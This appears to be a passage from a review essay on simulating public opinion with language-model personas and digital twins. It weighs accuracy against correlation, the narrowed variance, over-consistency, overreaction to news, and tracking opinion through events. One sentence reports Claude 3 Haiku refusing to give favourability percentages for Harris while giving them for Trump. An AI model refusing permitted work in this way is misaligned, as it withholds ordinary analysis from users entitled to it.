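González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025) report much better results for Chile in *Emulating Public Opinion*, a study funded by two companies, Empiria Lab and Pular Consulting. They turned the 1,482 people in a face-to-face CEP survey from 2024 into personas. Combining two versions of each description with four models and 16 questions gave 189,696 simulated profiles. The best result was for trust in political parties, where three of the four models matched 94% of people's answers.

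That figure doesn't show that the models could tell one Chilean from another. All three models had an accuracy of 0.940 and a precision of 0.883, where precision is the share of predictions of each answer that are correct, averaged according to how common each answer is. If 94% of people gave the most popular answer, a model that predicted it for everyone would have an accuracy of 0.94 and a precision of 0.94 × 0.94, or 0.884. Two of the models show the same pattern in their scores for trust in Congress. The models' answers evidently reflected Chileans' general distrust of their politicians. On a question with more disagreement, how the country's economy is doing, 13 models got between 44% and 55% right.

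González-Bustamante and colleagues also looked for bias between groups with GPT-4o-mini and found little. The model scored about 3 points higher for people aged 45 to 59 than for the youngest adults, with no significant differences by sex or between urban and rural areas. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test education or social class. A model that gives nearly everyone the same answer would also pass this test when the groups mostly agree, so the test can't rule out stereotypes.

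*Evaluating Silicon Sampling* (Ma, 2025) compares model answers with a survey of 6,076 people in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States about whether they accept facial recognition. Its main measure is an agreement score, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Given only demographic traits, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 scored between −0.02 and 0.06. Adding each person's experience of the technology and their views of its usefulness and reliability raised the scores to between 0.37 and 0.45.

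The study pools the four countries, so it can't show which one the models represented worst. It also appears to have left each respondent's country out of the prompts. Ma's list of traits doesn't include it, and the sample persona mentions "your country" without naming it. Without that information, a model can't reproduce any difference between respondents in China and Germany, which may partly explain the low scores for demographics alone. The improvement over those scores is real, but it required asking people for opinions very close to the one being predicted.

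### Can personas speak for people pollsters can't reach?

Persona panels might help estimate the views of groups that ordinary polls include too few of. Black Republicans were 121 of the 17,673 people in the Cooperative Election Study, so a poll of 1,000 would include about seven. Pollsters already estimate the views of such small groups with statistical models that borrow information from larger ones. A persona panel does something similar, and it can also draw on the language model's training data.

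This helps only if the model provides information about the group that a few interviews wouldn't. For Black Republicans, GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't. Its typical error across the 30 questions, giving large misses more weight as in the earlier calculation, was about 31 points. A random sample of three people would do slightly better, so the seven in an ordinary poll would be a better guide. Newer models may match a larger sample, but the others that Shor and colleagues tested still had median errors of between 19 and 34 points for Republicans as a whole.

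In a fairer test of the claim, Kim and Cho used real answers from 13 of their 14 age and sex groups to correct the persona panel, then predicted the answers of the group they had left out. With Gemini, the corrected panel missed by 6.2 points on average, compared with 8.6 for an ordinary regression on the same real answers. This is the best evidence here that personas can add something about people nobody has interviewed. But the advantage depended on the teenage groups. Without them, the regression missed by 6.2 points and the corrected panel by 6.7. With EXAONE, the corrected panel had no advantage even with teenagers included.

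The survey had interviewed all the groups in that test, so they were not really hard to reach either. For people surveys seldom reach, nobody has the answers needed to check or correct the personas. Many of these people are also missing from the training text. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that 37% of the world's population has never been online, and note that mainly oral cultures leave less writing for a model to learn from.

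Wang and colleagues also object to personas speaking for marginalised groups, and would do so even if the personas were accurate. Other people have often spoken for disabled people, with bad results. Caregivers of autistic people, for example, have pushed for medical treatment while many autistic people wanted accommodation and less stigma. Researchers have also studied blindness by blindfolding sighted people, who didn't behave as blind people do. Wang and colleagues accept some uses of personas, such as pilot studies that add to human participants, but they think replacing people does the most harm when the research is about what it is like to belong to the group.

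## Do simulated respondents vary and stay consistent as real people do?

A persona panel can get a group's average opinion right but misrepresent how its members' answers vary. Real Republicans disagree with one another, hold some views that don't fit their party, and mostly give the same answer when asked again a week later. Researchers can estimate a group's average opinion without reproducing these patterns. But to learn how divided Republicans are, which of their views go together, or how many of them to interview for an experiment, researchers need simulated respondents that differ from one another as people do.

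Simulated respondents can vary much less than real people, which can lead researchers to plan surveys that are too small. Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT give warmth ratings while posing as real election-survey respondents. Among real partisans, the preference for their own party had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 31.4 points, compared with 16.1 among simulated ones. The simulation also overstated how much this preference had grown since 2012. A researcher using the simulated ratings to plan a survey on that growth would calculate that 33 interviews give a 99% chance of detecting it. Based on the real ratings, that would take about 300 interviews, and a survey of 33 people would detect the growth only about 30% of the time.

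Nearly half of the associations between the simulated ratings and traits such as age, income and ideology also differed significantly from those in the human ratings. About a third of the associations that differed were in the opposite direction.

Newer models haven't fixed the lack of variety, and some produce less varied answers. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) first used GPT-4o, whose answers varied almost as much as people's when it was given only their demographics. A 2026 revision used Claude Opus 5.5 instead, and the standard deviation fell to 70% of the human one.

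Part of the narrowing comes from giving each persona only its most likely answer. If a profile explains a quarter of the variance in people's answers, a panel that always gives the best guess keeps only that quarter, so its standard deviation is half the real one. Drawing each answer at random from the plausible ones restores the spread, but a persona asked twice may then contradict itself.

### Opinions that fit together too well

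*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, from November 2026, tests whether simulated respondents vary and stay consistent as real people do, using three American surveys. In one, 622 online workers answered 14 questions about climate change, bank regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes, and most answered again ten days later. The researchers gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents and compared the simulated answers with the real ones. Two of the models, Qwen and Gemma, are open and small enough to run on one's own hardware, and the third, GPT-6.1 Sol, is a commercial model from OpenAI.

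| Simulated public compared with the real one (1 = the same) | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between opinions on unrelated issues | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Spread of opinion within each party | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Share of variance that party explains | 3.2 | 4.3 | 7.6 |

Across the three surveys, simulated respondents' opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance. GPT-6.1 Sol did worst on every row, but it answered all 14 questions in one response, which may have made its answers agree more. The open models answered one question at a time.

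Real people's opinions are much less consistent across issues than those of simulated respondents. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most people form their opinions issue by issue, and that only the politically engaged hold views that fit together. The simulated publics look as if everyone were an engaged partisan. Weighting doesn't help much, because it changes the totals but not how each persona's answers combine. Even after the researchers adjusted every question to match the human topline, opinions on unrelated issues were still 1.5 times as correlated among Qwen's simulated respondents as among real people, and 2.4 times as correlated among Gemma's.

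The usual remedies are telling the model that real people hold mixed views, giving each persona a life story, or raising the temperature to make the model's answers more random. All three weaken the correlations, but mainly by making each persona less consistent. Over ten days, 8.1% of people's answers moved from one side of an issue to the other. With these remedies, 14.9% to 18.1% of answers from Qwen's personas did, so a simulated panel interviewed twice would show about twice as much change of opinion as a real one. By contrast, nearly all of Gemma's personas switched sides less often than people do.

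### Giving personas opinions of their own

The proposed solution is to give each persona lasting quirks, which the researchers call latent predispositions. It works in four steps:

1. Each persona gets a random level of interest in politics. A quarter of personas follow politics closely, 35% somewhat and 40% rarely. Each also gets a random rating of how important it finds six values, such as tradition and personal success.
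2. For each issue, a random draw decides whether the persona is more liberal or more conservative than most people who share its general politics. Personas who follow politics closely never depart from their side's views. Those with some interest depart on about half of the issues, and those with little interest on about four in five.
3. The model answers each question as the persona, and the researchers read its probability for every option. They raise each probability to the power of 1 ÷ 0.15 and rescale the results to add up to 100%. Probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% become roughly 97%, 3% and 0%, so the persona nearly always repeats its answer.
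4. The researchers adjust the answers to match human polls, either for the whole public or within each party. If 60% of the panel's answers are "strongly support" but only 40% of people's are, the adjustment moves a third of each persona's "strongly support" probability to the next option.

One resulting persona is a white man in his thirties who went to college, calls himself a strong Democrat and a liberal, and rarely follows politics. Compared with most people who share his politics, he is somewhat more conservative on climate change and veterans' care, noticeably more conservative on taxes, and noticeably more liberal on banks and infrastructure.

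The researchers measured the error in each method's correlations between simulated answers, relative to the correlations between human answers, with every method tuned to make personas about 90% as consistent as people. Their method had the lowest error in all six combinations of survey and open model. In the survey of online workers with Qwen, its error was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative. A second sample of real people had an error of 1.10, so the method removed about half of the best alternative's error above that level. At the settings the researchers chose in advance, Qwen's personas switched sides in 7.4% of cases, close to the human rate.

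The improvement seems to come from the quirks themselves, since Qwen's error rose from 1.68 to 2.10 when the researchers replaced them with hobbies and daily routines of the same length. Results were mixed for GPT-6.1 Sol, which can't go through the third step because its probabilities aren't available. The new personas beat plain demographic ones when the researchers adjusted for the topline only. When they adjusted within each party, telling the model that people hold mixed views worked better.

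The fourth step limits the method's usefulness because it requires human answers to the same questions put to the simulated panel. A pollster who has those answers for each respondent can already see which views go together. The method could help someone who has only a poll's published percentages and wants to know, for instance, how many people support both a carbon tax and stricter gun laws. Because the quirks are random, the method can't show what any particular person thinks.

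### Copies of real people

A builder can also take the lasting differences between personas from real people, as digital twins do. Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. It followed a script that sociologists had written for another project, which covered people's life stories and their views on subjects such as race and policing, and it added its own follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. To get an answer from a twin, the researchers put the person's whole transcript into the prompt and told the model to imitate the person.

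The same people answered General Social Survey questions twice, two weeks apart. In the original study, the simulated twins matched 69% of people's first answers, while people's own second answers matched 81% of them. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's best-known result, a relative accuracy of 85%.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes the other large collection of twins. These twins were 72% accurate on held-back answers, a relative accuracy of 88%. The 500 questions covered personality, reasoning, attitudes to risk and money, and whether people would buy various products. The held-back tasks were mostly classic psychology experiments.

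Both figures suggest that a twin is nearly as good as the person it simulates. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 19 further studies on the Twin-2K-500 participants. Many of these studies were new, so they were not in the model's training data. They compared people with their GPT-4.1 twins on 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a certain article or apply for a certain job.

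The twins' average accuracy was again about 75%. But the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, averaged only about 0.2. Twins built from only 14 demographic facts were about as accurate as twins built from all 500 answers. On 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than people's. *Science Advances* has since published the research. According to *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a press release from the journal's publisher, AAAS, the twins are only slightly more accurate than a generic persona.

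### How 87% accuracy can go with a correlation of 0.2

Take an invented yes-or-no question that 80 people out of 100 answer with yes. Their twins answer as follows:

| | Twin says yes | Twin says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person says yes | 73 | 7 | 80 |
| Person says no | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The twins match 73 + 5 = 78 people. If 90 of the 100 would give the same answer when asked again, the twins' relative accuracy is 78 ÷ 90, or 87%. The correlation for a table like this is

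(73 × 5 − 7 × 15) ÷ √(80 × 20 × 88 × 12) = 260 ÷ 1,300 = 0.2.

Both numbers are correct. The accuracy is high because most people say yes and so do most twins. The correlation is low because the twins identify only 5 of the 20 people who say no. A program that answered yes for everybody would match 80 people, for a relative accuracy of 89%, without using any information about them.

Rating scales also inflate accuracy. Toubia and colleagues and Peng and colleagues give partial credit for near misses by dividing the size of the miss by the range of the scale and subtracting the result from 100%. If people's answers are spread evenly over a five-point scale, guessing at random scores 60% and always answering 3 scores 70%. Random guessing scored 59% in the first study and 63% in the second, so an accuracy of 72% or 75% is much less impressive than it sounds.

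Correlation can also differ widely between two kinds of twins when accuracy barely does. On one outcome in the 19 studies, a rating of how much people felt they lacked control, full twins' answers had a correlation of 0.56 with people's answers, compared with 0.11 for demographic twins. Their accuracy was 91% and 89%.

Some published correlations for twins are much higher than others because researchers calculate them differently. Peng and colleagues take one question and check whether the people who gave higher answers have twins who also gave higher answers. Park and colleagues take one person and check whether the twin gave higher answers to the same questions as the person did. A model can do well on the second test by knowing which questions most people give high answers to, even if it can't tell any two people apart.

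The relative accuracy of Park and colleagues' twins is easier to judge next to that of a rule that gives everyone the most common answer. These figures come from the 2026 revision, in which the researchers removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled something in the interview. The last two columns are derived from the first.

| What predicts the person's answer | Answers matched | Relative accuracy | Share of the possible improvement |
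|---|---|---|---|
| The most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Always predicting the most common answer already achieves a relative accuracy of 75%. Interviews close half of the gap between this baseline and people's consistency in repeating their own answers, and adding survey answers closes two-thirds. Demographics add almost nothing. By this standard, the best twins capture some of what distinguishes individuals, but far less than 92% of it.

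A correlation of 0.2 still has some value. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same background data, using some participants' real answers to each question to predict the others' answers. The model needed answers from about 180 participants to match the twins, which needed none, and its correlation stayed below 0.29 even with 650. People's answers to a new question may be hard to predict from anything known about them. The personal detail did not improve the toplines, however. The twins' average answer was about as far from the human average as a survey of ten people would be, and the demographic twins did just as well.

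### When more detail about a person helps

Personal detail raised accuracy from 60% to 73% in Park and colleagues' study but hardly at all in Peng and colleagues' study. The most likely reason is that the detail in Park and colleagues' study was closer to the questions. Their interviews and the General Social Survey both covered work, family, religion and politics. By their count, the interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and made it possible to infer the answer to another four in ten. Someone who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. A personality test is less useful for predicting whether someone will find an idea creative. Park and colleagues warn that an interview about fashion would be of little use for predicting exercise habits.

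The twins do not need very long transcripts, though. After the researchers deleted 80% of each transcript at random, the twins still matched 67.1% of answers, compared with 69.4% with the full interview.

The Dutch panel used by Jia and colleagues is a harder test because the personas had to predict people's answers from 2023 onward using their earlier answers. Personal information raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by only about five points. About three of these came from 34 background facts, just over one from a summary of the person's past answers, and another one from the past answers closest in meaning to each new question. Changing the model made little difference.

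Jia and colleagues also found that low variation in people's answers to a question best predicted that a persona would answer it correctly, followed by how few options the question had and how typical the respondent was. Personas did worst for people with rare patterns of answers. The same effect appears in the invented table, where the twins did well on the 80 people who said yes and badly on the 20 who said no. This is a problem for surveys meant to learn about people like the 20.

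The two studies found opposite patterns for politics and personality. The Dutch personas' answers were distributed most like people's on family, politics and religion, and least like them on social life, leisure and personality. The American twins had their lowest correlations on political questions and did relatively well on personality. The studies' different measures could explain this, but so could the information used to build the personas. The Dutch personas could draw on years of answers about politics and values, while 279 of the 500 questions behind the American twins came from personality tests.

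### Twins that are too consistent and too sensible

Detailed twins also come closer to people in how their answers vary and fit together. Park and colleagues compared twins that had only demographics with twins that had both the interview and the survey answers:

| | Demographics only | Interview and survey | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
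| Average correlation between pairs of answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The extra detail removed between half and two-thirds of each error and made the twins more individual. The demographic twins agreed with the person they represented 61% of the time, and with a model that had no information about that person 75% of the time. The detailed twins agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the uninformed model 64% of the time. Three of the researchers later founded Simile, which sells such simulations, but they designed the study and collected the data before that.

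Some errors remain no matter how much detail the twins are given. Participants in the same study also played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. No twin predicted people's choices better than guessing the average choice would, and the twins came closer than people did to making the choices that earn the most.

Toubia and colleagues' twins were also too sensible. About 45% of people, but only 4% of twins, refused a vaccine that has a 5% chance of killing the recipient but prevents a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. Another experiment suggested a high or a low number before asking how many African countries belong to the United Nations. People's guesses usually drift towards a number they have just seen, but the suggestion had no effect on the twins because 98.8% of them gave the correct answer, 54, which only about one person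 in ten knew. Because the twins know facts that most people don't, they would be a bad guide to how well the public understands an issue.

Twins also tend to react too strongly to experimental changes. Across five experiments, Park and colleagues' demographic twins overstated effects by a median factor of 8.2, and their detailed twins by 4.9. Effect size here is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, so answers that vary too little inflate it. The twins ranked effects from small to large much more accurately, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and human effects, though this is based on only five experiments.

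The personas with random quirks also reacted too strongly to what they read. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* tested news stories that framed government spending in different ways. The stories moved real people's opinions by 0.10 standard deviations on average, but moved Qwen's demographic personas by 0.64 and those with random quirks by between 0.39 and 0.48. A campaign testing messages on such a panel might learn which one works best, but would greatly overestimate how well it works.

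### Does adding a persona help at all?

A panel's builder might do as well without demographic descriptions. Taday Morocho and colleagues found no clear overall gain from personas on 31 questions from the World Values Survey. They described each American respondent with eight facts: gender, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity. Llama-2-13B matched 37.0% of people's answers without the description and 36.6% with it. Qwen3-4B matched 39.1% without it and 39.8% with it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and random guessing would have matched 27.3%.

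Both models are small, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so their low match rates are weak evidence about current systems. The profiles also left out party and ideology, the facts that models use most. But the size of the effect is consistent with results from much stronger models. Demographic facts raised GPT-5.4's match rate by about three points in the Dutch study. With Claude Opus 5.5, twins given demographic facts, including party and ideology, beat guessing the most common answer by only about one point.

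The description changed match rates little on most questions but raised or lowered them a lot on a few, which the averages don't show. Both models got better at predicting confidence in the United Nations, for instance. The biggest changes tended to be in small subgroups. Among respondents who had never had a job, the description cut Llama's match rate from 39% to 31%. Taday Morocho and colleagues therefore recommend checking a panel by question and by group, not only on its overall score.

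## Can a persona panel measure opinion about events as they happen?

The public can form a view of a war or a scandal within days, and a persona panel can estimate that view the same afternoon. Human polls take longer. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a survey that 3,488 members of the American Trends Panel answered between 22 and 28 June 2026, and the results came out in July. Some polls are faster. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) used five polls from the 2024 presidential campaign as benchmarks. The fastest reached 1,025 adults in three days, and the slowest took thirteen.

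StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study 2* advertises results in "under 2 hrs", compared with "weeks–months" for a probability-based panel. That comparison overstates the time saved, since Pew recruits its panel at random and needed only a week in the field. A short national poll would be faster by a few days. Those days could matter to a government deciding how to explain a military strike, or to a company whose product has just injured someone.

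The panel's main attraction may be the comparisons it allows, rather than its speed. Pollsters usually haven't asked about an event before it happens, so they often have only a measurement from afterward. A builder whose model finished training before the event can ask the personas twice, once with their profiles alone and once with the news added, and treat the difference as the event's effect on opinion. The builder can also ask about an event that hasn't happened, such as a strike that a government is considering.

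### Personas inferred from posts

*Persona-Based Simulation of Human Opinion at Population Scale* (Li and Conrad, 2026) makes the most direct claim that a persona bank can measure opinion about events as they happen. Its method, SPIRIT (Semi-structured Persona Inference and Reasoning for Individualized Trajectories), infers a persona from a person's public social media posts. Each persona combines structured attributes, such as personality traits and beliefs about the world, with a narrative about the person's values and experiences. A language model then answers survey questions, or responds to events, as that person.

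Li and Conrad distinguish this approach from most earlier work, which they say predicts answers from demographic correlations without representing individuals. The distinction matters for opinion about events because two women of the same age, state and party may read the same news story differently if one has a son in the army or distrusts everything on television. A demographic persona can't capture such differences, but a persona inferred from posts might.

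Li and Conrad compared their SPIRIT personas with the Ipsos KnowledgePanel, a nationally representative probability sample of American adults. The SPIRIT personas reproduced people's own answers more faithfully than demographic personas did, and the variation in their answers was more like that among people. Li and Conrad report that persona banks can work as virtual respondent panels, both for stable attitudes and for what they call time-sensitive public opinion.

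Demographic personas are a weak baseline. In the study of 1,052 interviewed Americans, twins with only demographic facts beat a guess of the most common answer by about one point. Success on stable attitudes also does not carry over to events, because a persona can describe someone very well and still contain nothing about what has happened since that person's last post. To settle the time-sensitive claim, a tester would have to compare the change a bank predicts with the change polls record.

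### Why events are hard

On 3 January 2026 the United States carried out airstrikes in Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Suppose that a week later the builder of a persona panel wants to know what Americans think of the operation.

The model's training data may end months before the strike. Without further information, the model can only draw on what people wrote about earlier American interventions, and the panel's answer would be a prediction about interventions in general. That prediction is sometimes close enough, but the builder cannot tell when.

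The obvious remedy is to retrieve news reports and put them in the prompt. This supplies the facts, along with the framing that journalists and politicians have given them, but it doesn't show how many people noticed or cared. Suppose 40% of the public has followed the event, and that 60% of those people oppose the operation and 40% support it. Among the other 60% of the public, 20% oppose it, 20% support it and the rest have no opinion. Then opposition in the whole public is

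0.40 × 60% + 0.60 × 20% = 36%,

support is 28%, and 36% have no opinion. A panel in which every persona has read the news would report 60% opposed and 40% in favour, even if the model had simulated the attentive public perfectly. To get the total right, the builder needs to know who has been paying attention, which is one of the things a poll is for.

Party cues may also be missing. Morris and colleagues report that party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variance in presidential approval and congressional voting intention, the two questions on which their panel did best. In the first days of a crisis, party leaders may not have taken sides yet, or they may reverse their earlier positions. If a president who campaigned against foreign wars starts one, his supporters' old views conflict with their loyalty to him, and a persona's profile doesn't show which will prevail. I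 expect a reversed cue to cause larger errors than a missing one, since the panel would put the parties on the wrong sides.

Many people answer "Don't know" when pollsters first ask about an event, and this is hard to simulate. Morris and colleagues' prompt sets the "Don't know" share at 2% to 5% for prominent questions and much higher for obscure ones. An event can go from obscure to prominent within a week, so the panel's builder has to guess how prominent it is, and that guess largely determines the simulated "Don't know" share.

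Finally, personas go out of date. The Verasight personas include whether the family's finances are better or worse than a year ago, which the researchers estimated from interviews conducted between May 2025 and March 2026. A trade war or recession would change many people's answers to that question, and might change some people's party, but the stored profiles stay the same until somebody collects new data.

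### Familiar questions and newer ones

The Verasight digital-twin study includes questions about recent events alongside standard political ones. Its errors, measured against Verasight's interviews, ranged from 1.8 to 12.8 points, but these are hard to compare because the questions have between three and six answer options. The last column below multiplies each error by half the number of options, which gives the share of the panel's answers that would have to change to match the interviews.

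| Question | Options | Average error | Answers misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which party's candidate for Congress | 3 | 1.8 points | 3% |
| Approval of President Trump | 3 | 2.1 points | 3% |
| Is the Iran operation a good use of tax money? | 3 | 4.6 points | 7% |
| Trump's pardons for the January 6 attack | 3 | 5.4 points | 8% |
| Approval of recent tariffs | 5 | 5.3 points | 13% |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 3 | 8.8 points | 13% |
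| Tax cuts, social spending or the deficit | 4 | 11.0 points | 22% |
| Would consider a new party's candidate | 5 | 10.1 points | 25% |
| How much heard about the Venezuela strike | 5 | 12.8 points | 32% |

On this measure the worst question is about twelve times as bad as the best, not seven times as the raw errors suggest.

The Venezuela and Iran questions are the most useful pair. Morris and colleagues attribute the Venezuela error to the training cutoff, saying the model had no information about the operation. But the question describes the airstrikes, the capture, the criminal charges and the lack of authorisation from Congress, and then asks how much the respondent has seen, read or heard. The model therefore had the main facts but no evidence of how much attention people had paid, and a fuller account of the strike would not have supplied that evidence.

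Party largely determines people's judgement on the Iran question. The panel misplaced 7% of answers on it, more than twice the share on Trump's approval but far below the 32% on Venezuela. The question gives no date for the operation, so the model may also have seen some record of it in training. Two questions are too few to establish a rule, but the results fit the idea that a panel can often predict which side people will take on an event but has much more trouble predicting whether they have followed it.

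Newness alone may do little to reduce accuracy. The panel did badly on the questions about tax cuts and a new party's candidate, neither of which concerns a sudden event. The models that Bang and colleagues tested did no worse on polls too recent to be in their training data than on older ones. But many recent polls ask about matters on which opinion has hardly changed, so this result shows that models can answer recently asked questions, not that they can detect changes in opinion.

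### What happened when the personas got the news

Morris and colleagues added a research brief on current news to each persona's prompt, and the results got worse on most questions. The personas treated the brief, and the national split of opinion they inferred from it, as instructions for how everyone should answer. Their answers converged and largely lost the individual differences the panel was meant to capture.

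Another method worked better, especially on difficult questions about recent events. The researchers asked a model to research the topic and estimate, without personas, the percentage of the whole population giving each answer. They then moved the panel's average halfway to that estimate by adding the same amount to every persona's log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of giving an answer divided by the probability of not giving it). For example, if two personas have a 20% and a 60% chance of supporting a policy, the panel's average is 40%. If the direct estimate is 60%, the target is 50%. Adding 0.49 to both log-odds raises the personas' chances to 29% and 71%, which average 50%.

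The adjustment preserves the order of the personas but shifts them all in the same direction, so it could not reproduce the effect of an event that raised support among Republicans and lowered it among Democrats. As Morris and colleagues acknowledge, the result blends simulated individuals with a forecast of the national total, and the improvement on recent events comes from the forecast. If the forecasting model could search the web, it might also find published polls that had already measured opinion about the event.

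Telling the model to reason step by step through each persona's party, ideology, past vote and news habits before answering reduced error more than any other single change, from an average of about 8.0 points to 6.7. A smaller version of GPT-5.4 performed about as well as the full one. Combining GPT with Claude left the error almost unchanged, which suggests that the two make similar mistakes. Using ten times as many personas also made almost no difference.

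Some of the error arises before the language model answers any questions. Census records don't include party or past vote, so the researchers predicted these traits for each persona with a statistical model, and the predicted totals missed the real ones by about 3.6 points. They attribute the remaining 3.0 points of their 6.6-point average error to the language model. Its share is probably larger than that, because errors from separate sources normally cancel in part.

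The party breakdowns are not much help in reading an event either. The average error was 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, because the model's estimates for each party were too close to an even split. Smith reports the opposite fault in Pew's test of digital twins, which tended to exaggerate differences between groups. A client using the Verasight panel to follow a crisis would probably underestimate how far the parties had divided, while Pew's twins might show a division that did not exist.

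Morris and colleagues think further training on survey data could reduce these errors. But for a new event, that would require surveying people about it first, which they point out defeats the purpose.

### One candidate's ratings through a campaign

Testing whether a panel can track changes in opinion takes repeated measurements, because a single question about an event tests only whether the panel gets the level of opinion right. Parikh and colleagues used a public dataset in which researchers had put election questions to about a dozen model set-ups nearly every day of the 2024 campaign. In one prompt, the researchers asked the model to predict what percentage of voters would give each answer to an exit poll question on whether their opinion of a candidate was favourable. The prompts contained no personas, so the study shows what models can infer about the public without them, which is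 the baseline a persona panel ought to beat.

All nine set-ups with usable answers overestimated Kamala Harris's favourability. The median prediction was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polls. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted above 80%, when the polls showed nearly equal favourable and unfavourable views. Web access didn't consistently improve the predictions, and averaging them over time didn't remove the error. For Donald Trump, the errors were only 5% to 10%, varied less between models, and depended on which poll was used for comparison.

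Old polls can't explain the excess for Harris. Her ratings were lower before she replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate in July 2024, so a model that reproduced those polls would have underestimated her. The contrast with Trump does fit the pattern in the Verasight study. Pollsters had asked about Trump constantly for nine years and opinion of him barely moved, while Harris's standing changed within weeks of her becoming the candidate.

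The comparison is slightly weaker because the models were predicting the views of people who would vote in November, whereas the polls covered adults, registered voters or likely voters between July and October. That could explain a few points of difference, but not a prediction above 80%. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

Some models in the dataset also refuse to answer, which is a practical problem for running a panel on live politics. Claude 3 Haiku declined to give percentages for Harris but gave them for Trump. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked about Harris on 23 September 2024, it predicted 42% favourable and 51% unfavourable, and its answer included the explanation that this assumed a slight improvement on current polls. For a model without web access, "current" polls are the latest ones in its training data, however old they are when the model is used.

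Yearly surveys make it easier to tell whether a model is predicting answers or repeating them from its training data. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) compared language models with several years of surveys of staff in security operations centres, which monitor organisations' networks for attacks. They turned off browsing and other tools, and included GPT-3.5 Turbo because its training data ends in 2021 and so could not contain the later surveys.

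Including an old model helps separate memory of survey results from general ability. Suppose a newer model beats GPT-3.5 Turbo by 15 points on a 2023 survey. The newer model's training data may include the results, or it may just be a better model. If it leads by only 5 points on a 2020 survey, whose results could be in both models' training data, the other 10 points of its 2023 lead are more likely to come from memory. The 2023 survey may also be harder for other reasons, but this comparison is still more informative than testing one model on one year.

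Across all their tests, which also included six security professionals and models posing as each of them, Giarimpampa and colleagues found that the models were consistent and wrong in the same ways. The models' answers clustered towards the middle of rating scales and showed less disagreement than the experts' did. The researchers recommend using models to pilot questionnaires and generate hypotheses, but not to replace experts. In a tracking study, consistency is easy to mistake for accuracy, because a panel that returns the same figure every week looks reliable even when opinion has moved.

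### When errors cancel and when they don't

There is a good argument that a panel could track change even if its levels are wrong. Write each estimate as the true share plus a bias. The estimated change between two waves is then

true change + (bias in wave 2 − bias in wave 1).

If support falls from 50% to 44% and the panel overestimates it by 6 points both times, the panel will show a fall from 56% to 50%, which is the correct change even though both levels are wrong.

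This depends on the two biases being the same. If they are independent and each is typically 4 points, the typical error in the change is √(4² + 4²) = 5.7 points, which is larger than the error in either wave. Between these two cases, the typical error in the change is 4 × √(2 × (1 − r)), where r is the correlation between the two biases. The last column shows how many people a pollster would have to interview in each wave to have the same error, assuming a fresh random sample each time and an evenly split question.

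| Correlation between the biases | Typical error in the change | Equivalent interviews per wave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7 points | 156 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 points | 313 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 points | 1,563 |
| 1 | 0 | no limit |

If a panel's errors at two points in time have a correlation of 0.9, a panel that is typically 4 points out on each estimate would measure change as well as two polls of more than 1,500 people each. A seller's panel could therefore be valuable for tracking change even if its individual estimates are mediocre, and this should be tested properly.

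A persona panel's bias cancels out of a comparison between two waves only if it stays constant. Trying to keep it constant means using the same model, personas and prompts in both waves, but then nothing in the second wave reflects what happened in between, and the panel's estimate stays the same. If real support fell by 6 points, the panel's bias has risen by 6 points and does not cancel. Giving the panel the news allows its estimate to change, but also introduces a new source of error in the second wave only.

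That error is probably an overreaction. In earlier experiments, simulated respondents reacted far more strongly than people did to what they read, and the most detailed twins overstated effects by a median factor of about five. If the same held for a news event, a real fall of 2 points would appear as a fall of about 10.

The other way to cover recent events is to switch to a newer model with a later training cutoff, but changing models can itself change the answers, as it did between two versions of GPT-3.5. A tracker that switches models halfway should run both on the earlier wave, so that a difference between the models isn't mistaken for a change in public opinion.

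### Reading posts instead of simulating answers

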